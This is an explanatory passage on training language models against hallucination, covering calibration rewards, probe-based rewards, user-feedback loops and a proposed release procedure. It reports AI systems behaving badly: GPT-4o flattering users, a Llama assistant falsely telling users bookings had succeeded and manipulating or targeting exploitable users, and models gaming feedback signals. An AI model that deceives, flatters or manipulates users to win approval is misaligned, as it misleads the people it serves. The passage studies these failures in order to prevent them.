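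According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some published confidence rewards are not proper scoring rules, so they don't necessarily encourage good calibration. One of them uses the plain difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without the smoothing, a model that is right 70% of the time would minimize its average penalty by always claiming 100% confidence.

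Wei and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model still gives false answers if it always answers. The developer therefore has to turn its low-confidence answers into abstentions or make sure that users see its confidence scores. *CalibraRL* combines the squared penalty for answers with a separate reward for abstentions. A wrong answer always loses at least one point, so the model can't escape the penalty by lowering its confidence.

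### Reading the reward from inside the model

Checking claims by web search throughout training is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of that checking with probes of the model's internal activity. The idea is that this activity may indicate whether a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently.

Researchers at the company Goodfire had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims in long answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B. They then trained one probe to find factual claims and another to estimate which were hallucinated. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must generate a separate text that keeps, retracts or corrects it. Further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the good ones. The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise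 its reward by altering its own internal activity.

Most of the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on continuing to monitor and correct answers after training. The trained model alone accounted for 10 percentage points. Retracting or correcting flagged claims added another 13, and inserting those corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it added 35, which made the rest of the answer more careful. Reaching 58% also required sampling 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and keeping the best. The original Gemma, without this training, had about 31% fewer hallucinations when given the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

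About 85% of the claims that the probes flagged were real hallucinations, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Of those they caught, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, a weakness shared with the F-DPO study.

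The researchers spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064. A developer still has to pay for the original labels and needs access to the model's internal activity.

### Choosing a method and combining it with comparisons

| Method | Checking required | Typical checker problem | What answers may lose |
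|---|---|---|---|
| F-DPO | Two labels per comparison, before training | An abstention gets the same label as an invention | Little in the published tests |
| Fact-ranked DPO | Every claim in several answers per prompt, before training | Errors remain in the winning answers | Detail, if lengths don't match |
| Binary reward | Every sampled answer, throughout training | Inventions pass if no page contradicts them | Uncertain details, and some right answers |
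| Three-way reward | Every sampled answer, throughout training | True answers fail because of their wording | Right answers, if the model abstains too much |
| Internal probes | Many claims before training, then cheap scoring | Many hallucinations go unnoticed | Little in the published tests |

F-DPO suits a developer who already has comparisons but doesn't have the resources to check answers throughout training. People would still need 7,500 hours to check the 90,000 answers in 45,000 pairs, at five minutes each. A smaller set may be enough, since Qwen2.5-14B had the same hallucination rate with half of the pairs as with all of them (1.2% in that experiment), though the rate rose to 5.0% with a quarter. For short questions with known answers, a three-way reward is more direct, and the developer can set the penalty for a wrong answer explicitly.

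None of these checks measures clarity, so comparisons are still useful. The safest way to combine them is to check the facts first, then have raters compare only answers with the same factual label. If two answers both explain correctly what the Production Guild does, the rater's preference can do no factual harm. If one wrongly describes it as a group-buying scheme, the fact-check should determine the choice. Requests for fiction don't need the factual label, and the F-DPO paper recommends its method for factual and safety-critical tasks, not for creative ones.

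Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer has to combine the scores for accuracy and quality. Adding them lets good style make up for a false claim. Suppose a false answer scores 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for style, and a true one scores 0.7 and 0.2. Adding the scores ranks the false answer higher, by 1.0 to 0.9, while multiplying them ranks the true answer higher, by 0.14 to 0.09. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by scores for legibility and for staying on topic.

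Whichever method the developer chooses, someone should review a sample of the answers the checker passed and a sample of those it rejected by hand before training starts. If the checker passes too many false answers, the model will learn to make things up, and if it rejects too many true ones, the model will learn to abstain. The final test should use a different checker, since a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of the one that supplied the reward.

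## Running the feedback loop on live users over repeated updates

A developer who trains once can inspect all the comparisons beforehand, but a live product keeps producing new ones. Users respond to the current model's answers, the developer trains an update on those responses, and the updated model writes the answers that users judge next. A small bias towards false answers can therefore grow over several updates, even if no single update looks alarming.

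### How repetition changes the result

In the PGGB example where 62% of choices go to "Perfect Guard Group Buy", training with a KL penalty of 1 raises the false answer's share from 30% to 41%. Suppose the developer repeats the process with new users who choose the same way. If each updated model becomes the next reference model, the share rises to 53% after the second round and 65% after the third. Each round multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.63, so three rounds with a penalty of 1 have the same effect as one round with a penalty of 1/3. If the developer instead keeps measuring the penalty from the original model, the ideal result stays at 41% no matter how many rounds follow.

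Repeated updates also change the choices users get. When 30% of the model's answers are false, 42% of sampled pairs contain one true and one false answer. When 95% are false, only about 10% do, and nearly all the rest contain two false answers. Users could then do little to correct the model even if they started checking answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version of the loop, in which paid raters compared answers from the best model so far in each new batch. It raises a similar concern, that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied and so limits the variety of new data.

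Unlike paid raters, users choose whether to rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart reaction, often as a conversation was ending. A user who believes the group-buy answer can tap the heart at once, but one who learns the next day that it was wrong has probably already closed the conversation.

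Repeated updates are not harmful in themselves. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small Qwen model more than doubled its performance on planning problems within five generations, because only correct solutions were used in the next round of training. The paper also warns that when users select the training data indirectly, they create an implicit reward that the developer may find hard to control.

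### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user feedback in a live product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

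OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

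Adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it, even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose the original reward gives 1 point to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees with the mistake, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With the thumbs reward at half weight, the correction still scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0. At full weight, agreement scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2.

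The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, based on their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

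OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some users an optional early trial. It also said it would block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when user tests look good. Until then it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a release. In the shorter account, it also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

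This episode does not prove that preference training causes hallucination, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Users gave thumbs ratings rather than pairwise comparisons, and the documented harm was sycophancy. Hallucinations may well have increased with it, but OpenAI published no measurement of them. The episode is stronger evidence about release decisions, because OpenAI gave favourable user tests more weight than a warning that proved correct.

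### What studies with real users measured

Han and colleagues tested the effect of giving user reactions more weight in training. They trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, then added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Real users sent each of the three resulting models at least a million prompts.

| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
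|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The most heavily weighted model sometimes said goodbye at every turn, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to earn a heart. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, so they considered it useful only for tone and style. Yet across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. The study covered a single round of training.

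The closest public record of a repeated loop, also from Meta, is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch. Trained annotators supplied the comparisons, partly on conversations from real traffic. In week-long tests, seven of the eight releases increased user engagement.

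Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, this win rate was only 43.7%. Engagement per active user then fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized, and they now try to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%.

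Their results also show how quickly a reward model goes out of date. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 56–58% in the next three batches, which run to the end of December. Guessing would get 50%. Retraining on all the data raised accuracy on the newest batch to 74.2%. A developer who reuses an old reward model in a later round may therefore be training on predictions that are only slightly better than guesses.

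A model can also pick up old habits again from the conversations it is trained on. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the model copying the style of its earlier turns, which were part of the training prompts. They didn't test whether false statements persist in the same way.

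The researchers also decided against using thumbs ratings as a direct reward. Users tended to rate the final answer and not the clarifying questions before it, or to give a thumbs-up during the pleasantries at the end. The researchers used predicted thumbs-up ratings only as one of several scores for selecting training examples.

Two other projects trained on logged conversations instead of a running product. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used 14,000 real conversations and treated each user's next message as feedback on the answer before it. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. The project ran only one round of training, on answers written by older OpenAI models, and a separate test of adapting to individuals used simulated users.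 *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also used fixed data and left a continually updating loop to future work.

### Repeated rounds with simulated users

Researchers can run many more rounds when a language model plays the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a method related to DPO that doesn't need paired responses. In one setting, the assistant's ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The user tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which is a hallucination because it contradicts the tool's output.

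The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Mixing in publicly available safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviours.

In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. An average can hide such a problem. For example, if the rate of false answers rises from 5% to 80% for 2% of users and stays the same for the rest, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points.

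Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real product. But with such users, a few rounds of ordinary training are enough to cause it.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) ran the loop for much longer, with 127 runs of up to a year. Small Qwen models worked on 30 tasks each simulated day and trained each night on the attempts that some judge had accepted. On a shopping task, models that trained on their true successes raised their score from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and the one run that lasted a year finished at 61. Models that judged their own work with access to the customer's comments peaked at 52 around day 6 and averaged 5 at the end of the year.

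A separate small model that read the customers' reactions did better than self-judgement at first, but an early version counted polite messages like "thank you so much for trying" as approval of a failed purchase, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. For two weeks, a stricter version kept four of five runs close to the models trained on true successes. Although very few of their training examples were failures, those four had declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

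In Kongsilp's customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had really changed their booking. The model reading their reactions interpreted them correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. After 30 days, the larger Qwen model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. False approval doesn't explain the whole fall, since models trained only on true successes also dropped, to 13%. The test measured completed tasks, not hallucinations, but someone who asks what PGGB means is similarly unable to see whether the answer is correct.

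### Feedback after the consequences are known

If users can't judge an answer when they receive it, the developer can ask them later. *RLHS* tested this for shopping advice by simulating the delay. A language model played a customer who talked to two versions of an assistant, decided what to buy and picked the better service. In ordinary training, the customer compared the services straight after the conversations. In hindsight training, the customer first learned whether the product had the feature they wanted. An assistant that invents a feature can win the immediate comparison, but in the hindsight comparison the customer already knows that the product lacks it.

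The researchers then recruited 200 real people to try assistants trained in each way.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A developer looking only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer hindsight training. Hindsight training also seemed to help outside shopping. On the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM collection, where higher is better, the starting model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the hindsight model 0.50.

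Developers of a live product could ask users later whether the code ran or whether the customer kept the purchase. Fewer people would reply, and the delay would slow each round. The question also helps only when the mistake has come to light, and a user who never has to contact the Production Guild may keep believing in the group buy for years.

### What nobody has measured in public

As of December 2026, no public study appears to have tracked hallucination across successive rounds of training on real users' comparisons.

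| Study | Who gave the feedback | Training rounds | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Real users, through reactions | One | Not reported for the trained models |
| Nie and colleagues | Annotators, through comparisons; real users, through reactions | 15 versions | General knowledge tests, before launch only |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real users, through logged messages | One | A general knowledge test |
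| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users, through ratings | Several | False claims about bookings |
| Kongsilp | Simulated users, through reactions | Up to a year of nightly updates | Completed tasks only |
| *RLHS* | Simulated users, through comparisons | One | Hallucination tests |

The gap is most frustrating in the work of Nie and colleagues, who had the versions and the users needed to fill it. Their charts for all 15 versions cover refusals, tone, formatting and obedience to instructions, but not truthfulness. Before launch, version 7 answered 79.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it came from. Developers of general chatbots may have better unpublished records.

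### A release procedure

No one has tested a complete procedure for keeping such a loop accurate, but the failures above suggest what it needs.

Before the first update, the developer sets aside about 1,000 factual questions to put to the starting model and every later version. The set should include questions about things that don't exist, tasks with a supplied source, and conversations in which a tool has failed. Repeatedly choosing releases by the same test favours versions that happen to do well on it, so the developer also needs a second set for occasional use.

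Before each round of training, someone checks the facts in both answers from a sample of the pairs users compared. The most informative figure is how often users prefer the true answer when the other is false. If they prefer it less than half the time, training on those choices is likely to make the model less accurate, and the developer should correct the factual pairs or leave them out.

Approval and accuracy need separate records, because an average of the two can rise while accuracy falls. These invented figures show how that could happen over three rounds:

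| Release | Users preferred it to the previous release | True answer won in audited mixed pairs | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Round 1 | 53% | 47% | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| Round 2 | 55% | 44% | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Round 3 | 57% | 40% | 56% | 29% | 15% |

Each release is a bigger success than the last if preference is the only measure. Comparing each release only with its predecessor doesn't help much either, because a rise of 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions is easy to dismiss as noise. The rise from the starting model is 9 points after three rounds. A limit of 4 points above the starting model would have stopped round 2. An audit of 300 mixed pairs would also have stopped it, because 44% is just far enough below half to be unlikely by chance. The false approval test can show whether the remaining errors have also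 become harder to notice.

Like Han and colleagues, the developer should limit the weight of user feedback by training copies of the model with several weights and keeping the largest one that doesn't increase wrong answers. The test has to include every other change planned for the release, because OpenAI's changes had each looked harmless on their own. As a rough ceiling, if a true answer earns 1 point more than a false one for correctness, and the user reward model sometimes overrates a false answer by 3 points, the weight must stay below a third for the true answer to score higher. For factual questions, the weight should be zero unless audits show that users' choices favour the truth.

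Nie and colleagues also cap each character's share of the training conversations at 3%. A similar cap on each user or topic would stop a small group from dominating the data. A cap wouldn't prevent the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, so the developer should also break the test results down by type of user.

Teams have to set the rollback rule before launch, when nobody is yet attached to the new version. They should specify what rise in wrong answers triggers a return to the previous model and who can order it. Expert testers should also be able to hold up a release until someone has explained their doubts, however much users like it. Releasing to a small share of users first limits the harm. Nie and colleagues typically gave a new version 10% of traffic for a week.

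After restoring the old model, the developer also has to set aside the choices used to train the failed update, the choices collected while it was live, and any reward model trained on either set. Otherwise, the data that spoiled the update stays in the loop. One of Kongsilp's shopping models learned from a single misread thank-you on its first night, kept replaying its bad examples, and still scored zero on day 60.
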